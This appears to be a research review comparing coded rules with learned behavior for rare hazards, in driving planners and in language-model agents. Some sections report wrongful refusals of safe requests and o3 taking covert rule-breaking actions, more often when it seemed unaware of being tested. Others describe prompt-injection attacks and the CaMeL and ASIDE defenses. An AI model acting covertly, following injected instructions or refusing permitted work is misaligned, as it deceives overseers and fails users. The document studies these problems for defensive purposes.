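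The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and inserts extra cars. Look copied the planners' settings from another dataset without adapting them to this test. Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own, and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, with a standard error of 1.4 points on the gain. The average of all sixteen was 33.5, so replacing learning with rules made little difference in itself, and most of the benefit came from two designs.

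The best planner uses hybrid A*, a search over positions and headings, to find a path that a car can physically drive and that avoids stationary objects. An optimizer then uses equations of vehicle motion to choose steering and acceleration for the next three seconds. At every time step, it compares the car's planned position with the forecast position of each moving vehicle.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain |
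|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 |
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 |
| Steers at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. If scenes without an inserted car count as the ordinary cases, the gain was 10.7 points larger with a standing car than in those, and 9.7 points larger with an oncoming one. Each difference is roughly twice its standard error, so the pattern is plausible but not certain.

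The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's own planner against cars that steer at the vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts don't anticipate the turn. Rules that rely on forecasts can't correct wrong ones, so the textbook planner avoids a position the other car won't be in. It also started more slowly, and in some scenes UniAD's planner avoided a collision only because it had already driven past the other car.

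Look checked whether the textbook planner simply drove more cautiously. Its advantage was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed over the first four seconds, so caution can't be the main reason. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's learned planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner clearly caused those crashes. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't determine whether perception or planning was the cause.

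A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, still did better overall on the same scenarios, scoring 44.9. It led on the easier scenarios, but the textbook planner led in the second-hardest group, 34.8 to 30.6. Because the two use different perception, we can't tell from these scores which has the better planner. UniAD is also an old model by 2026 standards, and a stronger learned planner might leave less for textbook methods to improve.

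### When the safe move breaks routine

In most of the hazards described so far, braking or steering around something is enough. Other rare situations require a driver to do something normally forbidden, such as entering the oncoming lane to pass a crash. Rule-based planners have done much worse in these situations.

The evidence comes from nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real traffic. It gives planners the correct positions of other road users, so it tests planning alone. For several years one of the strongest planners on nuPlan was PDM-Closed, which works entirely by rules and can't change lanes. It generates 15 candidate paths along the center of its lane, using five speeds and three small sideways shifts. It then simulates and scores each path and picks the best.

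*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a harder test made by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight situations, including construction zones, crash sites and lane changes in dense traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0. The table also includes a later result from *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) for STR2, a learned planner whose developers had greatly increased its size and training data.

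| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| STR2 | Learned, scaled up | 93 | 46 |

PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 0 at crash sites and 9 when it had to overtake a parked vehicle. It still scored higher than every other existing planner in the original study, and only the study's new hybrid of rules and a language model did better. However, its advantage over learned planners was not consistently larger in rare scenes than in ordinary ones. It beat DTPP by 19 points on ordinary scenes and by 17 on interPlan's rare scenes, while its lead over GameFormer was 14 points larger on interPlan than on ordinary scenes.

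Scaling didn't solve the problem either. STR2 slightly outscored PDM-Closed on ordinary scenes and was only 4 points ahead on interPlan. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of long-tail scenes in nuPlan's training data. That fits the experiments on coverage, since more recordings of lane-keeping don't teach a planner how to drive around a crash.

Results also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. In the original nuPlan test, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. PDM-Closed uses the same formula to generate its own paths. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead used a learned model that imitates human drivers to control the other cars, and the ranking of planners on hard scenes changed.

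| Planner | Type | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |

On a random selection of scenes with the learned traffic, the rule-based PDM-Closed still scored 2.2 points higher than the learned Diffusion-Planner. On the hard scenes it scored 8.4 points lower, so here the learned planner did relatively better on hard scenes than on random ones.

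The test favors the learned planners, however, because the hard scenes came from situations in which PDM-Closed was already known to do badly, which gives any other planner an advantage. A traffic model that learned from human driving may also suit planners that did the same. Still, the new traffic seems more realistic. When Peng and colleagues replayed the original human driver's path through the hard scenes, it scored 68.8 among the IDM cars and 85.9 among the learned ones. Testing among IDM cars therefore probably penalizes learned planners for driving like humans.

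### Hybrids, and what the rules allow

PDM-Closed's weakness came from its particular rules. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAD, a new rule-based planner that can change lanes and searches for a new route at every step. If the road is blocked, RAD temporarily relaxes the penalties for driving on the wrong side or outside the normal driving area. These changes raised the interPlan score from 42 to 72 and also improved results on ordinary scenes. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenes require only maneuvers that the older rules left out.

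They then combined RAD with LAD, a learned planner based on a language model. Two other teams have also combined rules with learning, and in each case we can compare the combined planner with its parts on interPlan.

| Hybrid | Rules alone | Learned part alone | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAD-LAD | 72 | 40 | 74 |
| SAH-Drive | 40 | 62 | 64 |
| Mosaic | 43 | 44 | 54 |

RAD-LAD has the highest score of any system here, at 74, but its rules alone score 72. In SAH-Drive, the learned part is stronger than the rules. It is a diffusion model, which generates varied candidate paths from random noise, and it supplements the lane-bound paths of PDM-Closed. A hand-written formula then scores all the candidates. When the car had to overtake, SAH-Drive scored 78, compared with 9 for its rules alone.

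The strong parts of both systems can propose leaving the lane. One system used explicit lane-change rules to do this, and the other used a generative model. A rule that only checks or scores paths can't supply one that was never proposed. Similarly, the guard on TFv6 could stop the car but couldn't find a way around.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gained the most from combining planners. At each step it takes one path from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some hand-written post-processing. It rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds and chooses the better of those that remain. If both fail the check, the car makes an emergency stop. The combination beat its better component by 10 points on interPlan but by only about 1 point on ordinary scenes.

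At crash sites, each planner scored 0 on its own and the combination scored 29.8. Switching between planners from moment to moment can evidently get a car past an obstacle that would trap either one alone. But there were only ten such scenes, so success in a few of them is enough to produce this score.

Le Large and colleagues also tested the safety check separately from the use of two planners. In 1,118 ordinary scenes, the full system caused 16 collisions, compared with 40 when they removed the check. With the check and only one planner, the system caused 17 or 15 collisions, depending on the planner. The safety gain therefore comes from the check, while the second planner improves the driving. Ten of the full system's 16 collisions resulted from simulation faults that no planner could have avoided, such as scenes that begin with the car already about to crash. Since this experiment used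 ordinary scenes, it doesn't show whether the check helps more in rare ones.

### What staged hazards leave open

Designers invent hazards partly because recordings contain so few usable ones. Hallgarten and colleagues first searched a standard nuPlan test set for scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60%, and found 51. Twenty involved simulation errors, eight involved unrealistic behavior by other cars, and in 13 the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. Only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or merging traffic, and these were also partly caused by how the simulator moves other road users.

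Invented hazards and hand-written rules both reflect what their designers imagined. When the same research community publishes a test and then writes planners for it, the rules can come to fit the test, even unintentionally. RAD appeared two years after interPlan and addresses the maneuvers that interPlan showed to be missing. Its improvement on ordinary scenes suggests that the new rules are generally useful, but a hazard that neither group thought of could still defeat them. Learned planners can also be fitted to a test if developers choose training methods by their scores on a public leaderboard.

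The simulators also leave things out. HUGSIM inserts only cars. Its score doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, so going around an obstacle is easier in the simulator than on a real road. nuPlan doesn't reveal perception errors. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

A benchmark's designers choose how many rare hazards it contains. Half the routes in Fail2Drive are unfamiliar, and crash sites make up an eighth of interPlan. A guard may prevent collisions in unfamiliar scenes but cause delays in familiar ones. Whether it is worth using depends on how often each kind of scene occurs in real driving and how serious real crashes are compared with a car that waits too long, neither of which a simulator can supply.

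## Benchmarks of AI agents with rules enforced in code

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "look up a reservation" or "cancel a reservation". The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, an ordinary program runs the tool, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. An agent's mistakes can therefore change a database or move money.

Designers can state a rule in an agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or they can write code that checks each tool call before it runs. This code is a rule layer, like the guard in the driving simulations.

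In τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, the airline policy doesn't let the agent cancel a trip once the customer has flown any part of it. Suppose a customer has flown the first leg and asks to cancel the whole booking.

If the rule is only in the prompt, the model has to look up the reservation, notice that the first flight has already taken place, remember the rule and refuse. If it gets any of these steps wrong, it calls the cancellation tool, which cancels the booking and reports success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on the airline tasks were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

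If the rule is in code, everything is the same until the model calls the tool. A short function then reads the reservation from the database, finds the flown leg and blocks the cancellation. The model receives a message explaining why and can try something else. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. With the check, agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while no version without it succeeded in more than one of 16 runs.

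### How many rules can code enforce?

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the terms. Only seven benchmarks had requirements precise enough to check against an agent's actions. In two of those, each rule applied to a single task. The other five were for agents with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules for the agent as a whole.

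They then went through the policies of three benchmarks for narrow agents: τ²-bench, CAR-bench (which tests a voice assistant in a car) and MedAgentBench (which tests an assistant for medical records). Only MedAgentBench came without a policy, so the researchers had language models write one, partly from an automated hazard analysis.

| Benchmark | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable in code |
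|---|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple measures were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. Most of these measures were checks on a tool's inputs, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five requirements, all medical, needed code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

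The 74% figure depends on the choice of benchmarks, and the share was lowest in medicine, where mistakes can do the most harm. Hong and colleagues also left out ten of the 34 medical rules they counted as enforceable, because writing them required medical expertise, such as knowing the correct dosage units for each drug.

### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues next ran agents with coded checks that blocked violations, and again with checks that only recorded them. The full policy was in the prompt both times.

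| Test and model | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with checks | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference in completed tasks at least this large if the checks had no real effect. The τ²-bench test had only 50 tasks, and the gains were six tasks for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5, so either could be due to chance. The gains on the other two benchmarks are probably not due to chance. I see no sign in any row that the checks made the agents less useful, which is the usual objection to them.

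When the agent wrote its own web requests, as in the original MedAgentBench, 39% of runs broke a rule, and 78% did when the simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. Replacing free-form requests with eight specific tools lowered these figures to 23% and 62% before any check blocked anything. Compared with the original version, the full set of checks raised task completion only from 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

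With the checks switched on, the violation rate was zero in every test. This result was guaranteed, because the rate counts only violations of rules that the code enforces, and the code rejects every call that would break one. The rate doesn't show whether the code expresses the policy correctly or how often the agent broke the remaining rules.

Better learning also made a large difference. On τ²-bench, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 lowered the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, without any rules enforced in code. The figure for GPT-5 could be as high as 30%, because the researchers couldn't classify another 10% of its runs. GPT-5 also completed 32 percentage points more tasks, a much larger gain than either model got from the checks. But an airline that must prevent a particular action can't rely on an agent that breaks some rule in at least one run in five. Both models are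 old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may well do better.

### When blocking an action helps

Hong and colleagues suggest that agents completed more tasks because the error message showed them what was wrong and let them try again. The driving guard couldn't prompt a second attempt in this way.

Reddy and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Four coded checks raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On tasks where a check blocked something at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the others it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. Adding checks brought no benefit in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already refuse many forbidden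 calls.

The checks also varied greatly in quality, and code enforces a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but only two of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage check should have been blocked.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) found that the benefit also depends on how often the model attempts forbidden changes. Enforcing the airline policy raised a 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference for a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely attempted them. As models improve, coded checks should add less to average success, even if the few violations they still prevent are serious.

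### Turning a written policy into code

Writing checks by hand is slow, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to translate policies into coded rules. With the rules enforced, the share of the agent's attempts to change airline records that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The study scored violations against a separate set of reference rules, so this result was not guaranteed by design. The agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, which accounts for some of the improvement.

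The translated rules were often faulty. In the airline test, 29 of the 79 candidate rules couldn't work as written. In the retail test, a requirement to verify the customer's identity first became a rule that blocked every tool, including those that verify identity, so the agent could never do anything. An automatic check caught such errors by comparing each rule with the list of available tools.

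Another error was harder to detect. A telecom policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule banned payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replays depend on past cases, so they are least likely to expose a rule that goes wrong only in a rare situation.

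### Policies that models enforce

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models enforce a policy without coded checks. Its test requests try to lead an agent into misusing a tool it is allowed to use, for example by transferring more money than the limit permits. Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in more than 98% of these tests when it hadn't seen the policy. With the policy in its prompt, the share fell to between 13% and 15%, but the model also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

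The 98% is high largely because the researchers built the test from requests on which an agent without the policy had made a forbidden call. The remaining 13% to 15% is more informative because it measures how often a strong recent model broke a rule that was in its prompt.

They also trained a separate guard model to judge each call before it ran. After ten rounds of training, the guard missed violations in about 8% of the episodes and wrongly blocked 6% to 7% of legitimate ones. It did equally well on groups of scenarios left out of its training, although these used the same kinds of policy.

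Shang and colleagues did not compare the guard with a full set of coded checks. Code would have had an advantage in that comparison, because they kept only test cases that a program could classify as compliant or not. They justify a learned guard by arguing that many policies exist only as text, and that someone has to encode a rule before a program can enforce it.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) argues that hard-coded rules alone can't easily stop an agent from breaking a rule through a series of individually harmless steps, such as adding permitted items to a shopping cart until the total exceeds the budget. But a running total is easy to program once someone has thought of it, and many of the errors made by the paper's own learned guard involved cumulative limits. A stronger argument for the learned guard is that it also works on new kinds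 of website. It was about 93% accurate on the kinds it had trained on and 91% on kinds it had not, whereas a coded rule does nothing on a site it wasn't written for.

### Coded rules that depend on a model's reading

Some systems use a model to interpret the situation and code to apply the rules. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for chat. A language model estimates the probability that each of 16 statements is true, such as "the request is figurative" or "the response gives harmful instructions". A logic program combines these probabilities according to written rules and recommends refusing, answering or keeping the original response.

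They tested it on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous.

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe requests | Wrongful refusals on safe requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language-model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help once in 200 unsafe requests, compared with 12 times for the judge, but it wrongly refused 36 safe requests instead of 13. Suppose only one request in 1,000 is unsafe and these rates hold. PL-Guard is then the better choice only if one harmful answer is at least

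(0.999 × 9.2) / (0.001 × 5.5) ≈ 1,670

times as bad as one wrongful refusal. In ordinary use the required ratio would probably be lower, because few safe requests sound as dangerous as those in XSTest.

The outcome depends heavily on PL-Guard's probability estimates. For example, when the base model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, PL-Guard estimated a 0.867 probability that the response was a refusal and a 0.621 probability that the context was harmless. The product, about 0.54, was above the threshold of 0.5, so the program correctly instructed the model to answer.

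The other request was for someone else's official record. The model estimated a 0.060 probability that the request was harmful and a 0.107 probability that the response was harmful. Their product is about 0.006, so the program let the answer through. The program applied its rule correctly, but the model's estimates were too low by the benchmark's standard. Chatterji and colleagues think the benchmark's label is debatable, since the answer only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

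### Separating control from data

Agents also read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. This text can contain instructions meant to take over the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, prevents these instructions from determining the agent's actions, without trying to recognize them.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email. In the design *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, and send the notes. An interpreter runs this program. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but it can't call tools or give instructions to the first model.

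The email could still supply the wrong address, so the interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before the notes go out, a policy written in code checks the tags and can block sending them to an address taken from an untrusted source.

According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the guarantee that outside text can't add a step to the plan holds as long as the second model has no control over which steps run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a theorem that also covers data. If the system labels data as untrusted, changing that data can't affect any value that still counts as trusted.

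This matters for rare cases because no email, however unusual, can change the plan, so nobody has to foresee what a malicious one will contain. CaMeL therefore rules out a whole class of errors, while the airline check rules out one forbidden action. But CaMeL doesn't correct a bad plan or stop the second model from misreading an address.

The separation prevents an agent from carrying out a request to "do what the email asks", because the necessary steps appear only in untrusted text. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL lowered task success by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

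### Do coded rules help more in rare cases?

None of these benchmarks sorts its tasks by rarity. The medical tests come closest, because one set has ordinary tasks and the other has users who try to manipulate the agent. The checks lowered the violation rate from 23% to 0% on the ordinary tasks and from 62% to 0% on the adversarial ones. Because both rates fell to zero, the 39-point larger drop on the adversarial tasks reflects only how much more often the model broke the rules there without the checks.

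The better argument for enforcing rules in code is that a check, such as one for flights already flown, gives the same answer whether the situation comes up daily or once in ten years, and it needs no training examples. But someone must have foreseen the situation, and the check must receive correct information.

Zhang, Kweon and Han tested the second condition with an agent that manages a project of interdependent steps. A coded gate kept its own record of which steps were finished, blocked or canceled, and refused actions that conflicted with that record. When the record was accurate, the agent completed 98% of projects without an error. When the researchers introduced about two errors per project into the record, success fell to 41%.

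Unfamiliar wording caused a similar problem. The gate relied on a language model to match each request to a step in the project. After another model rephrased the requests, the matching was still about 97.6% accurate, but with 44 requests per project, that meant roughly one mistake per project. The gated agent's success rate fell from 100% to 78%, while an agent without the gate did no worse than before. The gated agent still succeeded more often, at 78% to 50%.

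On another benchmark, where the agent had to judge from free text when a task was due, the gate lowered the smaller model's success rate from 63% to 55%. It blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

Unusual situations also tend to involve several rules at once, since policies often handle them through exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies when given them as text. Each of 1,000 conversations came with three versions of a policy, and the model had to list every rule that the conversation violated. The first version had independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third restated the policy using invented concepts.

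GPT-5.5, the best model overall, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with interacting rules and 12.9% with invented concepts. This measure is strict because a typical conversation violated about six rules and a single mistake made the whole list wrong. With interacting rules, most models made the largest share of their errors on exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase matched, even though other details ruled it out.

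Some of this difficulty comes from combining rules. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, its score on interacting rules rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. A smaller guard model improved from 2.0% to 42.3%. The same change didn't help GPT-5.5 with invented concepts. Code can combine rules without omitting an exception, but a model still has to decide whether the conversation meets the exception's conditions. Coded rules can also conflict. Yu and colleagues note that two rules that each pass inspection can together block an agent completely if each forbids the tool needed to satisfy the other.

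Hong and colleagues could not enforce 26% of the requirements in code. Some of these concern tone, some forbid invented information, and others prescribe a procedure for the conversation or require common sense. For example, agents in τ²-bench must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but that would also block it for a customer who asks the airline to pay for a hotel room. Where designers can't accept such a crude substitute, or didn't foresee the harm, the outcome depends on the safety behavior the model learned in training.

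## Experiments on language models' safety behavior where training data were thin

Developers teach language models safe behavior largely through examples, such as harmful requests paired with good and bad responses. These examples cover some kinds of harm heavily and others hardly at all. The experiments below test whether models also behave safely when faced with the kinds of harm that have few examples, and whether changing the training or architecture helps.

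### Harms that training barely covered

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed only the training procedure. They started with versions of three open models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, that lacked the usual safeguards. They then used direct preference optimization, a common method in which each example is a prompt with one safe and one unsafe response. Training raises the margin

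log [π(safe) / π₀(safe)] − log [π(unsafe) / π₀(unsafe)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response and π₀ the probability from a reference model. The model therefore learns to favor safe responses more than the reference does.

Kumar and colleagues sorted the training examples from easy to hard, whereas the standard procedure presents them in random order. They had the untrained model answer each prompt and rated an example as easier the more the answer resembled the safe response rather than the unsafe one. Training went through three stages of increasing difficulty, and the model at the end of each stage became the reference for the next. They did not change the architecture or the examples.

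The models were tested on three public sets of harmful requests. Of these requests, 39% involved kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts.

| Kind of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, standard order | Harmful responses, easy to hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
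| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| All kinds below 5% | 14% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All kinds at 5% or more | 86% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The rate of harmful responses fell by 22.2 percentage points on the thinly covered kinds of prompt and by 12.1 on the others, so the rare kinds gained 10.1 points more without any change in architecture. The proportional reductions were almost equal, at 75% and 73%. However, the well-covered group includes a catch-all category of prompts that aren't clearly harmful, on which both procedures did worst. Without that category, the group's rate fell by 84%, from about 13.8% to 2.3%. Better training removed most failures in both groups, and the rare kinds gained more points because they started with a higher failure rate.

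The number of training prompts for each kind of harm also doesn't fully explain where the failures were. Sexual abuse of children had the fewest training prompts but led to no harmful responses under either procedure.

An ordinary test would hardly have shown the improvement. On new examples from the same source as the training data, the models trained from easy to hard preferred the safe response only 1 to 3 points more often than the others. They also lost 0.9 to 3.0 points on a test of general knowledge. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on models that still had their original safeguards. Those models already gave few harmful responses, so there was much less room for improvement.

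### Refusal as a narrow special case

Safety training may reach some cases and not others because of how models learn to refuse. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its responses to 1,000 harmful requests with the same phrase, while the most common opening on ordinary requests appeared in only about 1% of responses. They suspect that a model learns such refusals as an isolated special case, with little connection to the rest of what it knows about language.

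In one experiment, researchers trained a model to respond to harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or with a safe answer written for that request. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful requests left out of training. It had learned to refuse much as it would have learned any other stock reply. The new requests came from the same dataset as the training requests, so the model's success on them doesn't show that it learned more than a narrow behavior.

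They also measured how well the behavior lasted. They trained three models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and then on another 10,000 ordinary requests. The table gives the share of harmful responses before and after this second round.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Safe answers written for each request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
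| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models trained on specific answers ended up safer in all three cases, though they still responded harmfully to most of the test requests. Qwen's rate of harmful responses rose 29.9 points with specific answers and 25.6 points with fixed refusals, so the version trained on specific answers ended up safer because it started from a lower rate, not because it forgot less.

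This experiment measures forgetting, not performance on rare requests. The account would explain poor coverage if a model refuses only requests that resemble the harmful ones it trained on and treats all others as ordinary, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether models behave this way. One result from Kumar and colleagues fits the idea. Standard training mostly makes the first few words of a harmful response less likely, while their easy-to-hard training also suppressed harmful text well into the response, nearly three times as strongly as standard training did.

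### Training that selects among policies

A model might also be capable of the right behavior but not use it in situations outside its training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

Researchers trained a small language model on example answers to multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B. Half of the answers came from a character called Alice, who answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B. The other half came from Bob, who does the opposite. After this training, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labeled A.

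Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On questions labeled B, it fell from 40% to zero, although only the label differed. The model still had the knowledge it needed, but training had selected Alice, who refuses questions labeled B.

A simple model explains the result. Treat the language model as a mixture of policies, where a policy is a way of responding to every possible input. Policy i has a weight wᵢ, the probability that the model uses it, and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. If the weights come from adjustable scores through the usual softmax formula, training changes each score at a rate of

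wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture).

Over time, only the policies with the highest training reward remain. The formula doesn't include what a policy does outside the training tasks. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead. Earlier training can therefore determine what happens in cases that later training never covers, which makes it a source of inductive bias.

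In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, training on three labels raised accuracy on those labels to about 60% and cut it to zero on the other three. Another version labeled the questions by year. After training on questions from 2025 and then 2026, the model still refused every question from 2027. Regular retraining on recent cases would not have fixed this model, because each round helped only with the year it covered.

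Barzdukas and colleagues describe these models as artificial and offer them as proof that such failures are possible. The experiments can't show how often ordinary training produces them. But real deployment contains differences that could act like the labels. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that safety tests often describe a dilemma in one short paragraph and ask the model what it would do. An agent in the same situation might have to piece the facts together from emails, chat messages and files, and it could choose among many more actions. They argue that good answers to the short descriptions are weak evidence of how a model would behave as an agent, and that current safety training has the same weakness. They accept that whether the answers and the behavior diverge is still an open empirical question.

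### Reasoning over written rules

A written rule can apply to cases that no example illustrates. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, tries to use this by teaching a model the text of its safety policy. First, a model writes out its reasoning and answers with the relevant policy included in the prompt. Another model selects the best results. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the selected results, so that the model learns to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that is given the policy.

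Guan and colleagues reported that the resulting safety behavior carried over to languages missing from the safety training, although the model's general training had included those languages.

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues put deliberative alignment to a harder test in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They used it to train OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then tested the model in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model recognized that it was being tested, since it took covert actions more often when its reasoning showed less awareness of a test. The figures also measure the combined effect of the whole procedure, so some of the improvement could come from additional safety training of any kind.

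A remembered rule, unlike one enforced in code, depends on the model to recall and apply it. Even GPT-5.5 often misapplied interacting rules that were in its prompt.

### Marking instructions and data inside the model

The most direct test of architecture concerns prompt injection. CaMeL counters these attacks with code around the model, while *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself.

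A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" becomes the same list whether it comes from the user's instructions or from an email that the model is supposed to summarize. The model has to work out the difference from context. ASIDE leaves instruction tokens alone and rotates data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers two at a time:

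(a, b) → (−b, a).

The rotation adds no adjustable parameters and preserves the relationships among the data tokens, so the model can reuse most of its earlier training. Zverev and colleagues then trained six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. The comparison models had the same training, plus text markers and a prompt that identified which part was data.

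ASIDE raised models' scores for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 points, with little change in usefulness. A model scores high when it follows an instruction in the instruction part of its input but ignores the same instruction in the data part. On one benchmark of injected instructions, the average attack success rate fell by 17.5 points on the in-distribution set (from 45.6% to 28.1%) but by only 9 points on the out-of-distribution set (from 45% to 36%).

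Nearly all of the improvement on that set came from two of the six models, and one model got about 5 points worse. The split is also an imperfect test of rarity, because the models had not trained on either kind of attack.

The rotation does seem to be what protects the models. When the researchers encoded injected text as instructions, a model with ASIDE followed it almost twice as often. But they tested only single exchanges, and the surrounding software has to separate data from instructions in advance. That is easy for an email program but harder for a general assistant, whose users may paste instructions and documents into the same message.

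Marking tokens only at the input may also not be enough, because the distinction has to last until the model produces its output. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports that in an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, the internal difference between instructions and user text peaked at layer 8 and then shrank toward the final layers.

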